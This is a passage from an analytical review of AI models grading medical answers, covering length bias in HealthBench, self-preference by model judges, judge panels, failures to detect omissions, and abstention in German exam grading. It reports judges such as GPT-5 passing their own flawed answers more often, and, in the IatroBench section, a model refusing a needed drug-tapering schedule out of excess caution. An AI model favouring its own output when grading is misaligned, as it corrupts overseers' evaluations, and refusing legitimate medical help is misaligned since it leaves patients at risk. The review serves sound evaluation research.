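| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 22 |

The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 44 points to 28.5. GPT-4o-mini seems to grade weak models leniently and strong ones harshly, so shifting its scores by a constant would not reproduce the published ones. The comparison is rough, because the first four models answered only 250 of the questions, with a standard error of about 2 points, and the Gemini version was newer than the one OpenAI tested. But chance is unlikely to explain o3's difference of almost 10 points.

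HealthBench also tends to reward length. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), who developed the MedHELM collection of medical tests, note that its criteria favour exhaustive and cautious answers. A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, even if the user doesn't need the extra material. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. It estimated the rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings.

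Adjusting scores for length can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 before adjustment, with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, with answers averaging 1,764. After adjustment, Sol led by 57.0 to 50.9. Like other corrections based on length alone, this adjustment can also penalize useful detail, and a rate estimated from OpenAI's models may not suit other companies' models.

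OpenAI now considers HealthBench close to its *noise ceiling* for the best models, so the remaining differences between scores may reflect the grading more than the answers. The adjusted scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all between 56.5 and 57.7. OpenAI therefore recommends HealthBench Professional, the newer test, where the same models' scores range from 45.9 to 60.5. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of healthcare tests, includes it with the length-adjusted score. The original remains useful for studying judges, and the next section describes how researchers reused it to test whether judges notice omissions.

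### Models grading their own answers

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models answer the HealthBench questions and grade all the answers. Their self-preference ratio is a judge's rate of wrong passes for its own answers divided by its average rate for answers from unrelated models.

When GPT-5 judged its own answers, it wrongly passed 998 of the 12,054 criteria they failed, or 8.28%. The rate for unrelated models' answers was 5.39%, so GPT-5 was about 54% more likely to overlook a failure in its own answers than in theirs.

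The researchers also calculated how far each judge's scores departed from the reference, relative to that judge's average departure. This gives the bonus a judge awards itself, in points out of 100:

| Judge | Wrong passes, own answers | Wrong passes, unrelated models | Ratio | Bonus for own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
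| gpt-oss-120b | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | -1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | -0.2 |

A judge with a lower ratio can still distort scores more. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a lower ratio than GPT-5 but inflates its own score by more than twice as much, because it makes many more wrong passes. Its bias also affects the scores of related models and their competitors. Under the reference grading, GPT-5's answers scored 23.5 points higher than Gemma 3 4B's, but the two models would have tied with Gemma 3 4B as judge.

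The ratio also misses part of GPT-5's bias, because it counts only wrong passes. GPT-5 disagreed with the reference on 14% of verdicts, but only about 2 percentage points of that were wrong passes. The rest were criteria that GPT-5 failed and the reference passed. GPT-5's extra wrong passes for its own answers come to about 350 of 48,562 criteria, enough to raise its score by roughly one point. Most of the 4.6-point bonus therefore probably comes from GPT-5 wrongly failing its own answers less often than other models' answers.

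Llama 4 Maverick's low ratio is not a reason to choose it either. It wrongly passed 17% of its own failures, twice GPT-5's rate, and 24% of other models' failures. A hospital that wants a judge to catch missing warnings would do better with GPT-5, as long as none of the models being graded is a GPT model.

### A reference made of model votes

A verdict counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the majority vote of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. No physician checked these verdicts. Suppose a GPT-5 answer mentions black stools, and the five models do not treat this as a sign of bleeding. GPT-5 would be right to pass the criterion, but the pass would count as evidence of bias.

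The vote can also hide bias, because a judge that helps set the reference will tend to agree with it. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, looked impartial with a ratio of 1.00 only because it had a vote. When Pombal and colleagues recalculated the reference without each judge's own model family, gpt-oss-120b's ratio rose to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Another objection is that GPT-5 writes better answers, so its failures may be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. The researchers tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only criteria that both models' answers had failed. The ratio was 1.30 against gpt-oss-120b, 1.44 against Qwen 3 235B and 1.46 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtle failures therefore explain at most part of the original figure. Establishing how much of the rest is bias would still require physicians' verdicts on the same answers.

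### Criteria that a program can check

Vague criteria could explain self-preference on HealthBench, since a judge can interpret them in its own favour. To rule this out, Pombal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two general benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. IFEval sets formal requirements, such as writing without commas. In LiveCodeBench, the judge predicts whether code written for a programming problem will pass each of several tests.

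The bias persisted. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of 20. On IFEval its ratio was 1.47, but that figure is based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures, too few to rule out chance.

A judge can be wrong even about an objective criterion, which has a definite right answer. GPT-5 checked the code by reading it and predicting the result, without running it. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code will probably misunderstand it again when checking. This is a clear case of the shared ignorance problem, because the same model wrote and judged the code. The same could happen with an objective medical criterion such as "gives the correct dose".

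The researchers argue that difficulty alone does not explain the result. They grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but was zero in the easiest. This grouping controls for mistakes that most judges miss, but not for those that only GPT-5 misses, so ignorance remains a plausible explanation for much of the bias.

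A judge's ability to recognize its own output may also contribute to the bias. Among nine open models, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The difference was much smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78). Asking GPT-5 to reason longer on IFEval did not reduce its bias.

### Which criteria and formats are worse

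On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues estimated how different kinds of criteria affect self-preference, using a sample of 400 conversations. They measured how much more authorship raised the odds of an over-generous verdict on one kind of criterion than on another:

| Kind of criterion | Compared with | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring communication to the user | No topic label | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
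| Emergency referrals | No topic label | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | No topic label | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Negative criteria | Positive criteria | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Emergency referrals are the most worrying of these. If a criterion requires the reply to send the user to an emergency department at once, and the reply is "get this looked at today", the judge has to decide whether that is urgent enough. A model that wrote those words may tend to accept them. The study did not test this explanation.

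Subjectivity cannot be the whole explanation. HealthBench also labels criteria by skill, and criteria labelled "communication quality" showed no more self-preference than those labelled "accuracy" (a factor of 0.97). The large factor for tailoring communication to the user is also very uncertain, because its interval is wide.

Negative criteria do have an effect, but it is small (a factor of 1.08). To penalise its own answer, a judge has to identify a fault that it did not detect, or did not treat as a fault, when it wrote the answer. Rewording the criteria positively might help slightly, for example by replacing "uses medical terms without explaining them" with "explains medical terms". But developers would gain more by making the criteria for emergencies precise.

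Pairwise comparison showed the most self-preference of the formats that Pombal and colleagues tried on IFEval. Scoring an answer on a scale produced about as little as yes-or-no criteria did. The researchers suggest that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it sees another alongside it. Another possible reason is that a slight preference can decide between two nearly equal answers but rarely turns a clear "not met" into "met". The researchers left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this comparison because of the cost, so it does not show how much changing the format would reduce those judges' self-preference.

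### What a vote between judges can correct

If a judge favours its own answers, one remedy is to add other models as judges. When a panel votes on each criterion, a GPT judge's wrong pass for a GPT answer stands only if other judges also vote to pass it.

Suppose five models judge answers by majority vote. Each wrongly passes 20% of failed criteria, independently of the others, but one passes 30% when the answer is its own. Its vote changes the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens in 15% of cases. The panel will wrongly pass 7.3% of the failed criteria in that model's answers and 5.8% in other models' answers. The model's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.5, but its failures are still about 1.3 times as likely to be passed as other models' failures, compared with 1.5 times when it judges alone.

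Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of the largest judge from each of five families on the two tests with checkable criteria:

| Answers from | LiveCodeBench, own judge | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, own judge | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
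| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it still passed GPT-5's failures four times as often as unrelated models'. For Llama and Gemma, that ratio fell below one half, perhaps because their errors are easier to spot. None of the reductions on IFEval was statistically significant. The researchers did not test a panel's self-preference on HealthBench, where they had already used a panel as the reference.

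Voting cannot correct an error that most of the judges share. To measure how common such errors are, Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed. Every "met" verdict on these is wrong, so judges who erred independently would agree no more than chance predicts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is zero when agreement is at chance level, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, so the judges were wrongly passing some of the same answers.

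The choice of judges should matter, but the evidence on how to choose them is weak. The researchers conclude from 2,497 possible panels that accurate judges contribute most to reducing self-preference. They base this on the average ratio of a panel's individual members, which was higher in panels with more accurate judges. They did not analyse the ratio of the panel's combined vote, so the result provides little evidence about which panel votes most fairly.

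### Dropping disputed criteria

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference on IFEval fell when they removed criteria on which the judges often disagreed. This takes little extra work once a panel has voted, and it removes the criteria on which a single biased vote is most likely to decide the verdict.

In medicine it could also remove the criteria that matter most. Judges may disagree about "lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care" because the reply gives one sign but not another, and a physician would want to examine that kind of case. In the warfarin example, dropping that criterion would raise the score from 13 / 25 = 0.52 to 13 / 20 = 0.65, although the reply would be no safer. Errors that all the judges make would remain. Sending disputed criteria to physicians would be better, because although it costs more, it uses their time where the models' grades are least certain.

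### Panels in medical studies

In the NYU Langone study that favoured general-purpose models over OpenEvidence, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues originally used GPT-4.1 alone to grade HealthBench answers, and GPT-5 was among the highest scorers. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that the test, the grader and a leading model all came from OpenAI. The researchers responded by replacing GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded by majority vote.

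Those three were also the general-purpose models under test. Each cast one of the three votes on its own answers, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate had no vote, so self-preference could still have biased the comparison against the clinical tools. The reviewer considered the panel an improvement but still somewhat circular, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. All 12 physicians in the study also ranked the general-purpose models higher, on a separate set of questions. The panel's possible bias therefore cannot explain the whole result, though it could have exaggerated the gap on HealthBench.

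MedHELM's panel averages scores instead of counting votes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rate an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of the nine ratings. Averaging reduces a single judge's bias but doesn't overrule it as a majority vote could. If one of the three judges rates its own answers 0.6 points too high, the panel will rate them 0.2 points too high. All three judges were among the nine models that Bedi and colleagues tested.

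As mentioned earlier, this panel agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.47 and 0.43). That result comes from only 56 answers, and the panel's 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The two kinds of material gave different results:

| Agreement with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
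| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Between clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On clinical notes, the panel agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other. ROUGE-L, which only measures word overlap with a reference text, did better than the panel there. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similar meaning, did slightly better than the panel on patients' questions and slightly better than the clinicians overall. The panel's lead over clinicians is hardly larger than BERTScore's, and few people would conclude from BERTScore's lead that it can replace a clinician.

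The comparison also favours the panel. Bedi and colleagues measured the panel's agreement with the average rating of at least two clinicians, but measured the clinicians' agreement with each other one to one. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. Bedi and colleagues also rescaled each rater's scores to the same mean and spread before comparing them, so we cannot tell from the 0.47 whether the panel was lenient.

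## Finding what a medical answer leaves out

The physicians behind HealthBench wrote down what each reply should contain, so the judge only has to check for it. Most medical answers come without such a list, so the judge has to identify what is missing. Model judges do this poorly. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that their judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. A prompt change that seemed to help mostly made the judges flag more answers as incomplete.

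### Why omissions are harder to grade than errors

If a reply states that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the judge can flag a false sentence. When a reply correctly warns against ibuprofen but leaves out the signs of bleeding, there is no false sentence to flag, so the judge has to identify the missing signs on its own and then decide whether this patient needed to know them.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) examined the harm that AI advice could cause in requests to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026).

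Models also have this difficulty outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find passages that researchers had removed from a text. They did poorly, but much better when a placeholder marked each gap. This supports the idea that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, cannot operate on text that is absent.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A GPT-family judge graded both versions against the transcript, and the researchers counted how often it scored the flawed copy lower, with ties counting half. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for removed ones. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar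 gap.

Physicians may not share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes, whether the mistake was an incorrect statement or an omission.

### Three rubrics and three judges

DeLucia and colleagues tested judges on two sets of answers to patients' questions. In MedExpert, five models each answered 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, which gave 540 answers. Clinicians listed what each answer omitted and how much harm that could cause. Answers with no omissions or only mild ones counted as complete, which left 34% incomplete.

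The other set was 1,281 HealthBench conversations, limited to single questions in English from people outside the health professions. HealthBench includes an "ideal" answer to each question but doesn't label it as complete or incomplete, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 check the answer against the clinicians' criteria. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria, and 77% of the answers were incomplete by that standard.

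The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a Llama model with extra biomedical training. Each used three rubrics of increasing detail:

- **A three-point scale** for whether the answer omits something of great clinical significance, something of little significance, or nothing.
- **A five-point scale** based on potential harm, from a critical omission to an answer that also anticipates later problems.
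- **A checklist** of yes-or-no criteria for the particular question. HealthBench already has such criteria. For MedExpert, the model wrote its own, with similar HealthBench questions as examples.

Excluding the checklist on HealthBench, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 Mini did best, with the five-point scale on HealthBench. No judge exceeded 0.56 on MedExpert, and OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage. With the HealthBench checklist, the judges agreed more closely with GPT-4.1 (0.85 to 0.93), as expected, because they used the same criteria.

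These results are too weak for a judge to save clinicians much work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, which is no better than choosing answers to review at random.

### Same verdict, different omissions

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often identified different omissions. The judge caught all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of these cases, some of them in 45.2% and none in 30.2%.

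In one example, a chatbot answered a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that the answer did not advise against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care, and a missing warning about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If a program rewrote the answer to fix only what the judge flagged, the answer would still lack the advice the clinician wanted.

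The example shows that the two lists differed, but not that the judge's was worse, since preeclampsia can be fatal. DeLucia and colleagues also overstate their case when they attribute most shared verdicts to coincidence, because 70% of the shared verdicts had at least some overlap.

When the judges disagreed with the clinician, they made two opposite kinds of mistake. When a judge flagged an answer that the clinician accepted, it objected to a gap that the clinician considered non-essential in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric. When it passed an answer that the clinician found incomplete, its explanation gave no sign that it had detected the omission in 49% to 77% of cases. A stricter judge would pass fewer incomplete answers but flag more acceptable ones.

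These percentages are approximate, because GPT-5 Mini sorted the explanations and was also one of the judges. The researchers put hand-labelled examples in its prompt but do not report comparing its sorting with how physicians would sort the same explanations.

### What examples in the prompt change

DeLucia and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts, with three graded examples for the three-point scale and ten for the five-point scale. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, Llama's F1 for finding incomplete answers rose from 0.07 to 0.61. F1 can rise without any change in how well a judge separates good answers from bad, so this increase does not by itself show that Llama became a better judge.

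Suppose a judge scores eight answers for completeness from 1 to 10, and the researchers flag every answer below a cut-off:

| Answer | Physician's verdict | Judge's score | Flagged below 4? | Flagged below 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incomplete | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Complete | 4 | No | Yes |
| C | Complete | 5 | No | Yes |
| D | Incomplete | 6 | No | Yes |
| E | Incomplete | 7 | No | Yes |
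| F | Complete | 8 | No | No |
| G | Incomplete | 9 | No | No |
| H | Complete | 10 | No | No |

With a cut-off of 4, the judge catches one of the four incomplete answers, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.40. With a cut-off of 8, it catches three but also flags two complete answers, and F1 rises to 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67. The scores have not changed, so the AUC is 9 / 16 = 0.56 in both cases. Flagging all eight answers without reading them would also give an F1 of 0.67.

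Most of the HealthBench results fit this pattern:

| Judge and scale | F1 without examples | F1 with examples | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-point | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama, five-point | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM, three-point | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| OpenBioLLM, five-point | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
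| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

F1 rose in every case, while AUC rose in three and fell in three. None of the judges beat the simplest strategy, which is to call every answer incomplete. Because 77% of the answers were incomplete, that strategy would give an F1 of 0.87.

Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so DeLucia and colleagues go too far in describing the AUC as flat in all cases. That increase is too large to be chance with 1,281 conversations, and moving a cut-off cannot produce it. The three-point scale may explain the rise. If Llama at first gave most answers the same score, the ties would have held its AUC near 0.5. Its scores became more informative, though the examples may have led it to use more of the scale rather than to find more omissions.

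With examples, Llama flagged 47% of the incomplete answers, up from 4% without them, but it also wrongly flagged about 28% of the complete ones, up from about 1%. These percentages are calculated from the published figures.

The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the few-shot prompts also told the judge to search for missing information and to reason in four steps. Together, these changes made the judges notice more omissions without treating them as serious. On the three-point scale, the judge overlooked the omission entirely in 77.0% of misses before the changes and 49.9% after. The share of misses in which it noticed the omission but underrated it rose by 27.3 percentage points.

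Fox and colleagues found little benefit from giving the judge worked examples when it assessed clinical notes. With their best hand-written prompt, which included eight examples about omissions, the judge ranked the flawed note lower in 64% of pairs, compared with 63% for their best judge without examples.

Examples in the prompt can make a judge more lenient or stricter. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study of answers to questions about videos, a judge accepted more answers when more of its examples were labelled "yes" (correlations of 0.76 and 0.79 on two datasets). *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), another non-medical study, reports that longer prompts with examples cut the share of errors that were too lenient from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy changed only from 96.6% to 96.0%.

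A developer who chooses mostly incomplete answers as examples may therefore get a judge that is stricter but no better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. That can be useful if the original judge passes nearly everything, but F1 alone won't show whether the judge has improved or only become stricter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking every judge for graded scores and applying the same cut-off rule to all of them, since default cut-offs are arbitrary.

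### Weaknesses in the clinician verdicts

The "clinician" verdicts on HealthBench come partly from GPT-4.1, and no clinician judged whether an answer as a whole was complete. If GPT-4.1 misapplied a criterion, a judge's correct verdict could be counted as an error.

The standard was also demanding, since 77% of the answers that HealthBench supplies as ideal failed it. A judge that passed one of them may have been closer to a physician's overall opinion than the label was. But every criterion had equal weight, so an answer could omit the one emergency warning that mattered and still count as complete. The paper's appendix adds to the uncertainty by defining a complete answer more strictly, as one that meets all the criteria.

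These problems do not explain the poor results on MedExpert, where clinicians identified the omissions themselves and the judges did even worse. But DeLucia and colleagues do not compare the judges with a second clinician, so it is unclear how much better a physician would have done.

The excluded checklist results still suggest that knowing what belongs on a checklist is harder than checking an answer against it. The judges reached an AUC of at least 0.85 on HealthBench with the clinicians' criteria, but only 0.50 or 0.51 on MedExpert with criteria that a model wrote. The HealthBench figure is inflated and the datasets differ, but the gap is large.

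### High agreement when little is missing

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge 1,080 answers to health questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website. Three annotators, most of them physicians, rated each answer, and the median rating served as the reference. On missing content, OpenBioLLM matched the reference for 89% of answers.

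The annotators, however, found nothing missing in 85.9% of the answers, a minor omission in 10.4% and a major one in 3.7%. A program that always returned "nothing missing" would have beaten four of the five judges:

| Judge | Agreement on missing content |
|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.89 |
| *Always "nothing missing"* | *0.86* |
| Med42-8B | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.79 |
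| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.13 |

OpenBioLLM leads this program by only 3.1 percentage points. Of every 100 answers, 14.1 are incomplete, so if OpenBioLLM never wrongly flagged a complete answer, it caught 3.1 of those 14.1, or 22%. If it caught more, it also flagged some complete answers.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when one verdict is very common. If OpenBioLLM used the three verdicts as often as the annotators did, chance agreement would be 0.859² + 0.104² + 0.037² = 0.75, and kappa would be (0.89 - 0.75) / (1 - 0.75) = 0.56. If it reported missing content in only 3.1% of answers and was right each time, chance agreement would be about 0.835 and kappa about 0.33. The published figures are not enough to tell which estimate is closer.

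DeLucia's results point toward the lower figure. When asked nearly the same three-point question, OpenBioLLM identified only 1% of the incomplete answers in either dataset. A judge that almost never reports a serious omission will often agree with physicians when 86% of answers are complete, but rarely when 77% are incomplete.

Mixtral made the opposite mistake. To score as low as 0.13, it must have reported missing content in at least 85% of the answers that the annotators judged complete.

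The reference was weak too. Krippendorff's alpha between the annotators was only 0.127 for missing content, although the statistic tends to be low when one verdict is so common. Taking the median of the three annotators' verdicts also discards any omission that only one of them noticed. This is a poor rule because omissions are easy to overlook, and the one annotator who noticed a missing warning may have been right.

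### Detailed instructions for physicians and models

One way to make grading more consistent is to divide the task into smaller parts. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to real patients' questions, written by physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. The physicians rated some answers as a whole (coarse annotation) and others sentence by sentence (fine annotation). Three physicians rated each answer, and the researchers measured their agreement with Randolph's kappa:

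| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of converting the sentence ratings. Rating single sentences improved agreement on correctness, because a physician can usually check a claim on its own. It lowered agreement on relevance, which depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks stayed low throughout. A missing warning does not appear in any sentence of the answer, and Bologna and colleagues suggest agreement was low because raters have to imagine what the answer should have said.

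The gain for correctness may look larger than it is. Randolph's kappa is calculated as if every verdict were equally likely by chance, so it does not correct for the extra chance agreement when one verdict is common. The physicians rated nearly all the single sentences correct, which raises kappa.

Detailed instructions helped GPT-4o less reliably. With the sentence-level instructions, its agreement with physicians on a three-point scale rose for correctness and risks but fell for relevance. When the researchers converted the ratings to pass or fail, agreement fell on all three dimensions. GPT-4o still agreed with physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as physicians agreed with each other, so it may have had less to gain from the extra detail.

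The format can also change how harsh the grades are. Physicians' answers scored 0.03 out of 1 for communicating risks when raters considered the whole answer, but 0.29 when they rated individual sentences. This may be partly because one sentence about a risk was enough to pass in the pass-or-fail version. An answer could then mention nausea, omit a dangerous drug interaction and still pass.

### Giving the judge a list to check

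A broad rubric can make physicians and judges overlook the same omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested chatbots on cases in which excessive caution could harm the patient. In one, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, cannot get a new prescription and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a tapering schedule but explained the danger and suggested where to seek a prescription.

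Gringras had two models grade the answers for harmful omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each answer against a physician's list of six to eight critical actions for that case, while Gemini 3 Flash used a general rubric. Gemini found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the 551 answers where Opus found one. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric on other answers agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other, or better (weighted kappas of 0.57 and 0.75, compared with 0.58). Gringras concludes that the rubric causes Gemini to miss omissions, partly because it limits the penalty for a refusal that directs the patient to usable help.

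The rubric probably explains only part of the gap between the models. When both used the same rubric on a sample of answers, Opus still scored omissions half a point more harshly on the five-point scale, compared with 0.91 points in the main comparison. Physicians checked very few of the Opus grades, so their checks can't rule out that the list made Opus too strict.

Fox and colleagues provide better evidence that a list helps, because they knew which fact was missing from each note. A model that had not seen the note listed the important facts in the transcript and graded how serious it would be to omit each one. A judge then checked whether the note contained each fact, and the program flagged the note if any critical fact was missing.

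| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List of facts, checked one by one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list-based check distinguished incomplete answers from complete ones better than the ordinary judge did, catching three times as many omissions with fewer false alarms. By contrast, telling a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised its detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%.

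How the program combines the checks also matters. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so an average score hardly separates them. A rule that flags a note for a single missing allergy separates them much better.

Even the best method missed almost two thirds of the omissions, and it did worse on real notes from commercial products. On those notes, the false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the fact-by-fact check and 44.2% for the single prompt. With a new cut-off, the single prompt's rate fell to 5.2%, and it caught 32.2% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but they released their data and prompts for others to check.

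The method also relies on the transcript to determine what the note should contain. There is no equivalent source for a patient's question, so the list, like a reference answer, would probably have to come from a physician or a clinical guideline.

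## Grading under uncertainty: German examination questions and incomplete cases

A judge that lacks grounds for a verdict could decline to give one (*abstention*) and leave the case to a physician (*deferral*). In a study of German examination questions, the best judges came close to physicians on average but never abstained. In a study of incomplete questions from patients and health workers, four judges often accepted confident advice that clinicians considered unjustified.

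### The MedQADE test

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a set of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question has one gap to fill, as in "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___." Five models answered every question with a single word or short term, producing 19,000 answers.

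Ten physicians labelled the answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". They were to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. All ten rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions, and a third voted where those two did not produce a majority. The majority verdict served as the physician reference.

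Nine model judges then graded the same answers with almost the same instructions. Physicians and judges both saw the answer on the flashcard, but only as guidance, because a different term could also be correct.

### How the best judge compared with a physician

On the core questions, two physicians agreed at an average kappa of 0.612. A majority of physicians is easier to agree with than one physician, so this figure is the wrong benchmark for a judge that researchers compare with the majority.

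Philipp and colleagues instead used a *leave-one-out* figure. They calculated the kappa between each of the ten physicians and the majority verdict of the other nine, then averaged the results, which gave 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. The difference is well within the margin of error. Gemini would have seemed better than a physician if it had been compared with the pairwise figure of 0.612.

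The other judges scored from 0.616 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 0.327 (Gemma 3 4B). The best panel combined five judges and scored 0.695, practically the same as Gemini alone, even though the researchers had picked it for its performance on these same questions.

The kappa calculation leaves out abstentions. Physicians could abstain on unfamiliar topics, but Gemini gave a verdict every time, so all its guesses counted. This slightly favours the physicians. It also means that kappa cannot measure whether a rater abstains when it should.

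### Self-preference behind a good average

Five of the judges had also answered the questions. Four of them passed their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other model families passed those answers. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers 4.4 points less often. Judges also favoured a related model's answers in five of six comparisons. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the judge whose grades were closest to the physicians', passed a related model's answers at least 4 points more often than unrelated judges did.

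A bias of this size hardly affects average agreement. If a judge wrongly passes an extra 10% of one model's answers but grades the other four models exactly as physicians do, the judge's overall agreement with physicians drops by only 2 percentage points, while the favoured model's score rises by 10 points. In MedQADE, the two best models answered 66.0% and 56.6% of questions correctly, so a bias of 10 points could reverse their order.

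These figures do not separate self-preference from general leniency. The judge's ignorance is another likely cause, because one-word answers leave little room for a recognisable style. However, the flashcard's answer should help a judge catch some of its own wrong terms.

### Judges that almost never abstain

Philipp and colleagues grouped the questions by how difficult the physicians found them and calculated how often each rater abstained:

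| Rater | Easiest | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of cases overall. The two that abstained more often, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, agreed least with the physicians, and their abstentions were largely unrelated to difficulty. A higher abstention rate therefore does not indicate a better judge.

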